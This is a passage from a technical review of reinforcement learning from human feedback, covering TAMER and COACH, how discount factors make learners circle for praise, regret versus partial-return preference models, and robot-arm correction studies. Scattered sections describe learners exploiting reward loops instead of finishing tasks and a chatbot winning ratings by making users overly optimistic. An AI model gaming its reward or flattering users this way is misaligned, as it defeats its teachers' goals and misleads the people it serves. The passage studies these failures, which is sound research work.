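In one task, the agent had to walk to a gold block. Deep COACH and a neural-network version of TAMER both learned to reach it consistently after a few attempts, but ordinary COACH did not. In the other task, the agent had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of a room. Deep COACH learned to do this with occasional lapses, the TAMER version often stopped, and ordinary COACH moved irregularly. Deep COACH needed fewer than 100 scores and 10 to 15 minutes of training per task. These results come from only five runs of the first task and three of the second, and two of the authors did all the teaching.

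The teachers gave less feedback as the agent improved, which Arumugam and colleagues describe as policy-dependent. However, a teacher with a fixed standard would also criticise less as the agent made fewer mistakes. Praise also nearly stopped while the agent was behaving correctly, which is stronger evidence of policy dependence, but fatigue could explain that too. The teachers also knew the theory they were testing, which may have influenced their feedback.

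If Deep COACH's own assumption is right, its reuse of old scores creates a further problem. To get more out of each score, it stores the score with the actions leading up to it and uses both again in later updates. It adjusts for how likely the current policy is to take those actions, but does not change the score. The +3 for a dog's first detour would therefore keep encouraging detours after the dog had learned the shortest route, when the advantage would be −3. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the lapses late in training to updates from stored experience. Outdated scores may have contributed, but the researchers did not test this.

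### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No direct replication of the dog experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. In an August 2026 review, Bahrpeyma still relies on the 2017 paper for the claim that feedback depends on the policy.

Tests on people other than the researchers are also scarce in the related field of learning from preferences. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review that found such tests for fewer than half of the methods proposed between 2012 and 2024. The paper's study had eight participants, who often gave different ratings to pieces of behaviour that earned similar rewards in the task. These differences could reflect preferences that the programmed reward left out, so they are weak evidence about whether the learner's policy affected the ratings.

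The video game scores from Ji and Chen come closer to showing that feedback depends on the agent's policy. But some of the near-identical snippets that received very different scores came from the same stretch of play. The policy probably had little time to change between them, so slow reactions or lapses of attention may be a better explanation. To test for policy dependence, researchers would have to compare one teacher's scores for the same behaviour before and after the agent improved.

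## Navigation tasks: how far ahead human reward looks

A teacher who gives a robot arm −1 for leaving a full cup near the edge of a table may be judging only the placement, or she may also be penalizing the spill she expects later. If her score includes the spill, a learner that adds up her scores will count the spill twice.

TAMER avoids this by using a discount factor of 0. Three years after presenting TAMER, Knox and Stone tested that choice in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), comparing discount factors in tasks that end when the learner reaches a goal. Their *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015) reported the same experiments and added tasks that continue after the goal.

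Most researchers had chosen discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9 for human rewards, which is unusually low, since the factor for programmed rewards is rarely below 0.9. One group had used 0.99, but their learner acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% as much as an immediate one.

### The loop problem

Suppose a robot is three steps from its goal and the teacher gives +1 for each step towards it. The attempt and the reward both end when the robot reaches the goal. The robot could instead circle nearby and earn +0.5 a step on average, because the teacher praises it for turning towards the goal and punishes it too little for turning away.

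With a discount factor of 0.99, going to the goal returns 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. Circling forever returns 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, so the robot circles. With a discount factor of 0, the robot compares only the immediate rewards, +1 and +0.5, and takes the step towards the goal.

| Discount factor | Three steps to the goal, then the task ends | Endless loop | Three steps to the goal, then back to the start, for ever |
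|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.19 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | No limit | No limit |

In this example, the loop is the better choice when the discount factor is above about 0.79. A bigger reward at the goal can change that, but the reward for the last step would have to be about +49 at a discount factor of 0.99, and no finite reward is big enough at 1.

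Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. It arises easily because teachers tend to give more praise than criticism, as Sophie's did. In two earlier studies with TAMER, 45 of 46 teachers gave more positive reward than negative in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of these teachers trained Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines a game.

Scores that already look ahead can create loops even if the teacher makes no mistakes, because a learner that also looks ahead counts the value of the goal again at every step. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 10, and the teacher reduces the score by 10% for each further step the robot will still need. From three steps away, a step forward leaves two to go and earns 8.1, while a step back leaves four to go and earns 6.6. A learner with a discount factor of 0 steps forward because 8.1 is higher. But both scores are positive,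 so a learner with a discount factor of 0.99 can step back and forth for ever for a return of about 690, compared with about 27 for going to the goal.

A discount factor of 0 avoids the double counting, but the teacher then has to judge each step, and the robot can't work out a better route than the one she rewards.

### Tasks that end at the goal

Knox and Stone first reused the scores of 19 people who had taught TAMER agents the Mountain Car task. They gave a new learner the rewards that TAMER had learned to predict from each person's scores, and let it practise for 4,000 attempts at each of several discount factors. With a factor of 1, the learner ended up with the worst possible performance for all 19 sets of scores. With a factor of 0.99, this happened for 18 of them. In every case, the learner collected more predicted reward per attempt at 1 than at 0, even though it did worse at the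 task. All five of the learners that Knox and Stone watched at 1 were moving in loops.

However, these teachers had scored a learner that ignored later reward, and they might have scored a different learner differently. The next experiment therefore had people teach live at each discount factor. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, they taught a simulated robot frog called Kermitbot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps of about 0.8 seconds each. Teachers pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1, and could press repeatedly for a stronger signal. Training stopped once the robot reached the water five times or took 300 steps.

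The robot predicted the teacher's scores as TAMER does, but it also had the map. It recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step, so it was nearly always following the best plan for the scores it had received. If it failed, the cause was probably its objective rather than poor planning.

All ten people who taught with a discount factor of 0 got the robot to the water five times, as did 7 of 8 people at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. Results at 0.99 fit this downward trend. Knox and Stone plot the success rates without stating them, but these counts match their significance tests. The groups are small, and the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 0 to 1 is very unlikely to be (p = 0.0006).

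Knox and Stone then searched the 42 sets of learned rewards for loops and found at least one with a positive total in 35 of them. Even among teachers who gave more negative reward than positive, half had created such a loop.

The robots that never reached the water had also received a higher proportion of positive reward than the others taught at the same discount factor. This suggests that the praise was keeping them away from the water, since the failing robots should have received less praise if it only reflected performance.

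Teachers seem to have partly adapted to this. All of them gave mostly positive reward at a discount factor of 0, while most gave mostly negative reward at 0.99 and 1. One person teaching at 0.9 said the robot barely responded to the reward key and only the punishment key worked. So the balance of praise and criticism depends partly on how the learner uses feedback, and designers can't assume that people will score the same way when the learning method changes.

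### Tasks that continue after the goal

In the continuing version, the learner treats reaching the water as a move back to the start, with more reward to come. The teacher still sees the robot reach the water and begin again. This helps because, as the last column of the table shows, repeating the route for ever at a discount factor of 0.99 returns 100, while the loop returns 50. Adding the same amount to every reward also no longer changes which plan is best, because the robot can't earn more by putting off the end.

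The robot reached the water five times for 14 of 20 teachers at a discount factor of 0.9, 19 of 23 at 0.99 and 12 of 23 at 1. These success rates did not differ significantly between any two discount factors, though the difference between 0.99 and 1 came close (p = 0.057). The lower rate at 1 is unsurprising, since both the route and the loop then have unlimited returns.

This weakens the case that human scores only make sense with a discount factor of 0. A learner can successfully add up future scores if finishing the task doesn't end its reward.

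Adding up the scores also had advantages. Knox and Stone started the successfully trained robots from each of ten squares off the best route. Of the 19 robots trained at a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten. When the researchers blocked the usual route near the end, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one of 14 robots trained at 0.9 and one of 12 trained at 1 did, and none trained at a lower factor. The scores must have contained some information about where the goal was, as well as which way to turn. The first test is less clear than the second, since robots trained at different discount factors may have explored different amounts of the maze.

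But 30 squares is a very small world, and few robots can recalculate the value of every situation they might face. Knox and Stone tried a learner that mostly updated squares close to its current position, as many standard methods do. In the continuing task at 0.99, it took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the full planner. Every square started with a value of zero, so squares where the robot had already received praise looked better than untried ones. The robot tended to stay near the start, where the teacher couldn't give it feedback on the squares near the water.

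A designer might try to remove loops by making every reward negative, so that each extra step lowers the total. This works if the task can end only in success. Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water, and with negative rewards the robot does best by jumping in, because that ends the task soonest. In their experiment with the pit, the full planner again did much better than the weaker one when the task continued after the robot reached the pit or the water. When the task ended there, the weaker planner did better, perhaps because it was worse at finding loops.

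They advised using a discount factor of 0 in current applications and treating long-term learning from human reward as a research problem.

### Why teachers reward loops

Loops are a problem only for a learner that tries to collect reward, and teachers may not expect a learner to do that. A child who gets a sticker for using the toilet might do it again to get another, or she might take the sticker to mean that she did the right thing. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, note that psychologists have often assumed that feedback works through the same learning processes as any other reward. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people teach as if that were true.

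The task took place on a three-by-three grid, with a dog in the bottom left corner and a house in the top right. A path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares were garden. The teacher had to train the dog to reach the house by the path. After each move, she set a slider that ran from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

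In the first experiment, 39 people scored 24 separate moves, each by a different dog. Ho and colleagues then added up the scores for a loop of four right moves and two wrong ones, which goes up the path, cuts back through the garden and returns to the start. The average total was +1.20, and 36 of the 39 people gave the loop a positive total. A dog trying to maximize its reward could therefore keep repeating the loop and never enter the house.

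The teachers seemed to think that dogs take later rewards into account. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), the fuller account by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, reports that 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. This matters because a learner that cares only about the next reward has no incentive to follow a loop.

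People may have meant praise as a message and treats as an incentive, and mixing them on one slider may have blurred the result. Another 80 people therefore used either a physical scale, from shocks to biscuits, or a verbal one, from harsh scolding to strong praise. Positive loops appeared in the scores of 36 of 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one, so people apparently used treats and praise in much the same way.

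Teachers differed in what they rewarded, though. In the 2015 analysis, 17 of the 39 broadly rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, which creates an even simpler loop because the dog can walk back and forth between two squares of path. Only one teacher gave scores that suited a reward-collecting dog.

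The loops are also evidence against the idea that people's scores are pure advantages. If the dog's policy stays the same and there is no discounting, the advantage of a move is the value of the new square minus the value of the old one, plus any penalty for the garden. Around a loop, the changes in value cancel, so the advantages can't add up to more than zero. In the first experiment, a teacher could have imagined a different policy for each dog, so the policy might not have stayed the same, but the second experiment used a single dog.

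### Whether teachers stop rewarding loops

The second experiment tested whether loops disappear as training goes on. Thirty-seven people taught one dog over eight game days. The dog was scripted to improve gradually, take the right route perfectly on days six and seven, and then walk the loop on day eight. The average total for the loop was still +0.67, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog was perfect for seven days before it walked the loop, and the average fell to +0.19, which isn't reliably different from zero.

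Teachers had therefore cut their praise, though they still rewarded correct moves along the path. Ho and colleagues argue that someone trying to remove the loop could easily have made its total negative, and that other loops may have remained. Their teachers followed the dog's progress closely. In the eight-day version, their ratings of its ability correlated with its scripted ability at about 0.95 on average, so a failure to notice that the dog had learned can't explain the remaining praise.

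These dogs were scripted and walked the loop only once. In a third set of experiments, Ho and colleagues had people teach real learning algorithms. Some algorithms tried to collect reward and could exploit a loop, while others treated each score as evidence about which action the teacher wanted. The researchers varied whether the learners sometimes acted at random, and they presented some learners as preschool children instead of dogs. They conclude that people had a strong bias towards using feedback as communication across all three sets of experiments. This doesn't rule out that some teachers adjust when a learner exploits their feedback.

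Kermitbot's teachers adjusted their feedback, but often not enough to prevent positive loops. In the version that ended at the water, 14 people taught at discount factors of 0.99 or 1, where loops do the most harm. Most of them gave more negative reward than positive, but 10 people's scores still contained a positive loop when training stopped. The teachers trained the robot for at most four minutes after a short practice session, so people with more experience might learn to avoid loops.

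### Forecast or message

A score could be a forecast of how well things will go after the action, or a message about whether the action was right. Either reading explains why teachers reward loops and why a learner with a discount factor of 0 does well. The loops are evidence against treating scores as ordinary rewards, but they can't show which reading is correct.

Changes in praise over time are more useful evidence. A clumsy dog that steps onto the path may still wander into the flowers, whereas a trained dog will probably carry on to the house. If people score a step by what they expect the learner to do next, the same correct step should earn more as the dog improves, but it earned less. The decline fits better with praise as a message, which becomes less necessary once the dog has understood it. However, the simple message model that Ho and colleagues tested doesn't predict a decline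 either, because it doesn't account for what the learner already knows. Fatigue could also have contributed.

Some people praised the dog for walking the wrong way along the path. It is hard to explain this praise as a forecast, since the dog was getting further from the house. They may have been teaching it the easier task of staying on the path before teaching it where to go.

The size of the scores is weak evidence that people were forecasting. In the eight-day version of the dog experiment, people gave larger rewards for correct moves closer to the house, as they would if they discounted more distant rewards. The longer version showed no reliable difference. Kermitbot's ability to get round a blocked route suggests that people's scores contained information about the goal, but a teacher who just praised the last step more would have the same effect.

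Related work on punishment supports reading feedback as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something. This would be odd if punishment worked only by attaching harm to an action.

On this evidence, messages explain more of what people do than forecasts do. But a message can still depend on a forecast, since whether the teacher calls the cup's position wrong may depend on what she expects the arm to do next. A better test would compare two pieces of behaviour that have gone equally well so far but leave the learner with different prospects, as studies of the regret model do.

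## Trajectory comparisons: judging what would happen next

A teacher can also evaluate a robot's behaviour by watching two short clips, often only a few steps long, and picking the better one. She doesn't have to decide whether a cup near the edge of a table deserves a score of −1 or −0.3. Because each clip stops at a fixed point, researchers can also separate what has happened from what the teacher thinks would happen next.

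The learner infers a reward function from the teacher's choices. It needs a model of how a person with a given reward function would choose, and looks for the reward function that makes the teacher's actual choices most probable. If the model is wrong, the learner can infer the wrong reward function even from a careful teacher.

### Partial return and regret

Most research uses the partial-return model. A clip's partial return is the sum of the rewards within it, and the model assumes that people tend to pick the clip with the higher sum:

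P(pick clip 1) = logistic(partial return of clip 1 − partial return of clip 2)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns a difference x into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that the partial-return model ignores important information. One of their examples compares two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a likely crash but scrapes the wall. The model favours the first clip because that car hasn't lost any reward yet, although most people would presumably pick the second.

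They propose a model based on regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best that was possible from its starting state. Despite the name, it doesn't refer to the teacher's feelings. If every action has a predictable result, then:

regret = value of the start − (partial return + value of the end)

Both values assume that the robot acts as well as possible from that point on. A perfect clip has a regret of 0, and any mistake raises it. People tend to pick the clip with less regret:

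P(pick clip 1) = logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step, and two clips each show it taking two steps from a place three steps from its goal. In clip 1, it ends up one step from the goal. In clip 2, it rolls into a dead end, and someone has to fetch it, which loses it 10 points.

| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 2, if the teacher thinks the dead end has an exit |
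|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the start | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the end | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| Regret | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The two clips have equal partial returns, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The regret model gives clip 1 a 99.99% probability of being preferred. But if the teacher wrongly believes that the dead end has an exit one step from the goal, the regret model also predicts an even split for the same clips.

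The figure of 99.99% depends on the units. If the penalty were 0.1 for each step and 1 for fetching the robot, the difference in regret would be 0.9 and the probability 71%. Researchers therefore have to fit the scale to people's choices.

Regret is closely related to the advantage that COACH uses, but regret compares each action with the best possible policy instead of the learner's current one. A clip's regret therefore doesn't change as the robot improves. The regret model can't explain why people gave the virtual dog's step opposite scores after different histories, unless those histories changed what people thought the dog could achieve.

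### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a game in which a van makes a delivery on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep costs $50 and ends the trip. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin earns $1, and a roadblock costs $1. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these amounts and drove the van themselves on practice maps. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips and could also answer "same" or "can't tell".

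Knox and colleagues removed 58 of the 143 participants for poor answers to questions about the rules and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 usable answers. The results therefore describe people who understood the task and paid attention, and may overstate how well ordinary teachers would do.

The researchers first looked at two sets of clip pairs, one in which the partial returns differed by 1 and one in which they differed by 2. Within each set, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001). The partial-return model can't explain this.

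They then measured how well each model predicted answers it hadn't seen, using the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer (lower is better). Guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicted answers better than partial return, but it left most of the variation in them unexplained. The pairs were unusually hard to predict because the researchers chose many on which the two models disagreed.

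With about 18 to 90 comparisons to learn from, a learner using the regret model also reached near-optimal driving more often than one using the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected some of these comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model, which produced driving worse than random without them.

One reason for its poor performance is that adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher partial return. The learner therefore can't distinguish a penalty of 1 per step from a reward of 1 per step. If it learns the reward, the van gets the highest return by never arriving, much like a robot that circles for praise.

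These results show that people's choices depend on where a clip starts and ends, but they don't show what people expected to happen afterwards. Knox and colleagues calculated the values of those positions from the rules of the game, assuming perfect driving, and didn't ask participants what they thought the van would do next. Someone could make much the same choices by following a simple rule, such as preferring the van to end up closer to its destination, without imagining the rest of the trip.

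The best route in the game was also hard to work out, so participants probably didn't know the exact values. Ho and colleagues asked their dog trainers to rate the dog's ability, but few studies of clip comparisons ask teachers directly about their expectations.

### When the teacher's expectations are wrong

The regret model assumes that the teacher can recognise good and bad behaviour, which causes errors when she believes something false. Suppose the teacher who thinks the dead end has an exit picks each clip half the time. A learner that has correct information that there is no exit, and treats her as having it too, cannot attribute her choices to a false belief. It can instead explain them by inferring that she values entering the dead end at +9, and it may then drive into dead ends.

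Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a model that separates what the teacher wants from what she believes. They score each clip by its bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + the teacher's estimate of the value of the end

The probability of a choice is again the logistic function of the difference in scores. The teacher's estimate can be wrong, and the learner infers both the estimate and the rewards from her choices. In the dead-end example, it could learn that she dislikes every step and believes the dead end is close to the goal.

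A learner can tell which explanation is right from many clips, but not from a single pair, because a reward affects how a person judges any clip that contains the rewarded action, while a belief about a place matters only if the clip ends there.

Marklund and Van Roy demonstrated this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One of them wrongly believed the robot could leave through a wall and come back in on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both.

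On a grid of only 25 squares, it took about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than eight times as many as Knox and colleagues had from 50 people. The researchers had made the problem harder by leaving out pairs that ended on the same square.

Their proof that the method works assumes that the teacher expects the effects of a clip to wear off eventually. This assumption fits poorly if the robot breaks a cup, since the cup stays broken, but they show how to extend the result to some other cases. Their model also keeps the teacher's beliefs fixed, whereas a real teacher might see the robot get stuck and realise that there is no exit.

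The separation also depends on people choosing as the model describes. If they choose by partial return, the learner still recovers the right reward function, because it can set all the estimates of the future to zero. But if they choose by regret and have false beliefs, the learner can infer the wrong reward function with any of the three models, because the false beliefs affect how people judge each action as well as the end of the clip. Marklund and Van Roy had no human participants, so their work doesn't show how people choose. Knox and colleagues had tried a similar model with correct values for the end of each clip, and learning with it did no better than learning with regret.

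False beliefs also matter when the learner uses the wrong model of how people choose. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people choose by regret but the learner assumes partial return, and so treats advantages under the best policy as rewards. Marklund and Van Roy show that with unlimited data this does no harm if the teacher understands the task, because those advantages rank policies in the same order as the true rewards. If she misunderstands the task, the learner adopts the policy that would be best if her beliefs were true.

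Even a teacher who understands the task perfectly may not expect the robot to act perfectly. *SP3O* (2026) presents a learning method that assumes she judges a clip partly by what the robot's current policy would do next, and argues that people can learn what it would do from the clips themselves. If a clip ends one step from the goal, the regret model assigns that position a value of −1. A teacher who has seen the robot wander might value it at −6, and raise her estimate as the robot improves. Her choice between the same two clips could then change during training, even though her goal and her understanding of the task stayed the same.

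### Changing how people compare clips

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to make people compare clips more as the model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits people better. They taught everyone the same rewards in the delivery game and randomly assigned them to groups.

| Change | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
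|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to use one of them, then comparing clips from the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The same training, then comparing clips from a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small | Not reliable |

In the first experiment, the numbers appeared beside the clips, but nobody told participants to use them. Showing the numbers can't work in practice, because a designer who could calculate them would already know the reward function. Training people is more realistic. The researchers taught people to calculate partial return or regret, gave them practice with feedback, and then asked them to compare 50 pairs.

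Training people to use regret also helped the learner find a good reward function. Training them to use partial return led the learner to drive worse than with no training, even though people's choices fitted the partial-return model better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards with that model. Following the learner's assumptions more closely therefore does not always make a teacher more useful.

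In the third experiment, people trained on the van and then compared clips of a spaceship flying to Earth. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out, and those who had trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because untrained people already fitted the regret model better than people trained on partial return fitted theirs. The untrained people's fit supports the original finding in a second game, although some of the same researchers ran both studies.

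In the last experiment in the table, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no reliable effect, perhaps because people were already judging the decisions.

When chance is involved, a bad decision can have a good outcome. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Regret compares each action's expected result with that of the best action, so luck doesn't affect it. The alternative is to judge the change in expected return, which is the partial return plus the value of the end state minus the value of the start state. A lucky result increases this measure.

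To separate the two, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. Neither of two reworded questions reliably moved people towards its intended model. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it moved answers towards regret instead (p < 0.05). With only ten people per group and several comparisons, that shift could easily be due to chance.

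The small groups are a weakness in most of these experiments. The statistical tests treat each answer as a separate observation, but one unusual person could supply 50 of them. The first experiment is the most convincing because it had about 40 people per group.

The results still show that a teacher's answers can change even when her goal and the behaviour she is judging stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would shape a learning system. A designer who changes the instructions halfway through a study may therefore mistake a change in how teachers answer for a change in their goals.

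### Removing the need to predict

A designer can also choose clips that leave the teacher less to predict. If both clips end in the same state, her estimate of what follows is the same for both and cancels out. In Marklund and Van Roy's simulations, such pairs made learning faster, especially when expectations about the future strongly influenced choices. But with these pairs, the designer can no longer compare a safe ending with a dangerous one.

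A designer can also show whole attempts, after which no future reward remains. If two completed attempts began in the same state and chance played no part, the partial-return and regret models make the same prediction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole attempts for this reason, using simulated choices. But the learner then has more difficulty working out which actions made one attempt better, because a teacher who prefers one ten-minute delivery to another may be reacting to a single turn.

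A third option is to show the teacher what happens next. *RLHS* (2025) does this for chatbots that give advice, showing users a simulated outcome of their decision before they rate the conversation. Otherwise, a chatbot can earn good ratings by making users too optimistic. The same idea could help with robots if a simulator can predict whether the cup will fall, but any error in the simulation would affect the teacher's judgement.

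### Physical robots

No study published in 2026 seems to have replicated the delivery-game results with people watching a physical robot. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list robotics as future work. Researchers can calculate the value of every position in the grid games, which is much harder to do for a robot arm in a kitchen. A person watching a real arm may also have to guess how strong it is or whether its grip will hold.

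In the user study for *CRED* (2026), people compared six pairs of robot trajectories in a tabletop task and six in a navigation task, and physical robots then used the rewards learned from these choices. The study tested a method for selecting useful comparisons, so it provides little evidence about what people expected to happen after a clip.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) starts from corrections instead. It uses data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects, and who could step in while it was moving. The method turns 876 corrected movements into comparisons between parts of a movement or versions of it. Some variants of the method assume that, before stepping in, the person thought the arm's behaviour was getting worse.

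People often step in to prevent something that hasn't happened yet, so corrections may reveal expectations more clearly than ratings do. But a person who stops the robot arm may expect it to drop the object, or may just dislike how it is moving. To tell which, researchers could pause the arm at that moment and ask her what she thinks it is about to do. They could also test the dead-end example by showing all participants the same two clips and telling only half the participants that there is an exit.

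## Robot arms: how mistakes and competence change feedback

When a person stops a robot arm and moves it herself, her movement is an instruction, and her decision to step in is a judgement that the arm was doing badly or was about to. If she lets it carry on, many learning methods treat that as approval. Someone who has watched an arm fail all morning may decide differently about stepping in from someone who has watched it succeed, even when the arm's movement is the same.

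### Supervising a strong or a weak arm

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 people in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour, and could take hold of the arm and guide it at any point. The arm was programmed to succeed in 75% of attempts for half of the participants (the strong arm) and in 25% for the other half (the weak arm). In half of the planned failures, the arm went for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it missed the holes altogether.

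The researchers also varied how easily people could read the arm's motion. Predictable motion followed a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated the path towards the target so an observer could guess the target early. In illegible motion, the arm first headed for holes it wasn't going to use. Combining the two levels of competence with the three kinds of motion gave six groups of ten people each.

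The researchers had scripted the arm's plans, and it never improved, however well people taught it. Participants believed that it was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often, but the researchers paid everyone the full bonus.

The study examined three assumptions that are common in methods for learning from corrections:

1. People step in only when the robot has departed far enough from the task.
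2. People can tell whether a correction is needed.
3. People trade precision against physical effort, so a more effortful correction should be more precise.

Wang and colleagues predicted that people would trust the strong arm more than the weak one. They therefore expected people to correct the strong arm later and miss more of its failures, and to correct the weak arm more often when it didn't need it.

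For the first assumption, they measured how sensitive people were to the arm's errors at the moment of the first correction in each attempt. One measure, divergence, compares the targets suggested by the motion so far with the correct target. A lower divergence means the arm still seemed closer to doing the right thing.

| Average at the first correction | Weak arm, legible | Strong arm, legible | Weak arm, predictable | Strong arm, predictable |
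|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the movement began | 14.8 s | 13.6 s | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Share of the path still to come | 4.4% | 16.1% | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Divergence | 0.0075 | 0.0047 | 0.0078 | 0.0051 |

People corrected the strong arm earlier than the weak one, the opposite of the prediction (p < 0.01 for every comparison in the table). Wang and colleagues report no such difference when the motion was illegible. They suggest that people expect a lot of a strong arm and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a weak one the "benefit of the doubt". Similarly, people in the dog experiment were more lenient with a dog that had behaved badly before.

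The divergence result is weaker than it looks. By the published rates, about a quarter of the strong arm's corrections interrupted movements that would have succeeded, compared with hardly any of the weak arm's. An arm on its way to the right hole tends to have low divergence, so these unnecessary corrections may have lowered the strong arm's average. The researchers also treated 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent in their tests, which they acknowledge may have made the results seem more certain than they are.

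### Whether people know that a correction is needed

The second assumption also failed. According to the paper, people missed 11.3% of the weak arm's planned failures but 2.8% of the strong arm's (p < 0.0001). They also corrected 9.8% of the strong arm's planned successes and 2.0% of the weak arm's (p = 0.017). Legible motion didn't reliably improve their judgement.

However, the missed failures don't fit the paper's other numbers. Thirty people supervised each arm, so the weak arm had 1,440 planned failures and 480 planned successes, and the strong arm had the reverse. The published rates imply a number of corrections that can be checked against the number the researchers analysed.

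| | Weak arm | Strong arm |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections implied by the published rates | About 1,290 | About 610 |
| Corrections implied if the two rates for missed failures are swapped | About 1,410 | About 570 |
| Corrections analysed | 1,411 | 539 |

The same problem affects the failure rate for the weak arm's uncorrected attempts. The paper gives 4.1%, but the published rates imply about 26%. Averaging over people instead of attempts can't explain a difference that large.

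Swapped labels on the two rates would explain most of this, though only the raw data could show whether that happened. If they were swapped, people missed more of the strong arm's failures, as the researchers had first predicted. That would count against the idea that high expectations made people watch for any slip, because people doing so shouldn't miss more failures. Instead, they would have been worse at judging the strong arm in both directions, perhaps because they had less practice at correcting it or paid less attention.

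The finding about unnecessary corrections is more reliable. The strong arm had only 480 planned failures but received 539 corrections, so at least 59 were unnecessary. But the standard deviation between people was 17 percentage points around an average of 9.8%, which suggests that a few people made a large share of the unnecessary corrections.

People missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second (p = 0.0095). The arm's success rate stayed the same, so the teachers themselves changed, probably through practice. The effects of competence on missed and unnecessary corrections mostly remained when the researchers left out the first 4, 8, 16 or 32 attempts, so they weren't just due to people getting used to the arm.

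An unnecessary correction still shows the robot a correct placement, but if the robot treats silence as approval, a missed correction can teach it that a failure was acceptable. Wang and colleagues therefore advise designers to accept some unnecessary corrections in order to reduce the number of missed ones.

They consider only the third assumption supported, and the evidence for it is weak. They measured precision by how close the shape was to the correct position and angle when the person let go, and effort by the force the person applied over the whole correction. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.01 to 0.18 across the six groups, and was distinguishable from zero only for the weak arm with predictable or illegible motion. So a learner can't safely assume that a more forceful correction is more precise.

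### When people step in

If people step in at different points depending on what they want and expect, the timing of a correction carries information. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 3,585 corrections from 120 people to find out how much information it carries. The researchers attribute the data to the earlier experiment, but the 2025 paper reports half as many people, so the dataset has presumably grown.

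They trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would step in, using seven features of the arm's motion, including how directly it was heading for the target, how smoothly it moved and how efficient its path was. The network consistently identified corrections better than one that used only efficiency, which is the usual basis for predicting when people will intervene. Removing distance to the target from the features improved the predictions, and the researchers suggest that people pay more attention to how the arm is moving than to how far it has to go.

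The robot can then use the timing of a correction to estimate which target the person wants. For each possible target, it estimates how likely someone who wanted that target would be to step in at that moment. If the person grabs an arm heading straight for the red hole, red becomes a less likely target. The robot combines this with where the person takes hold of the arm and the direction in which they first push it. For corrections in the first 90% of the movement, adding the timing gave a better estimate of the target than the position and push alone. Timing didn't help when the latest corrections were also included, or when the robot already had the position where the person let go.

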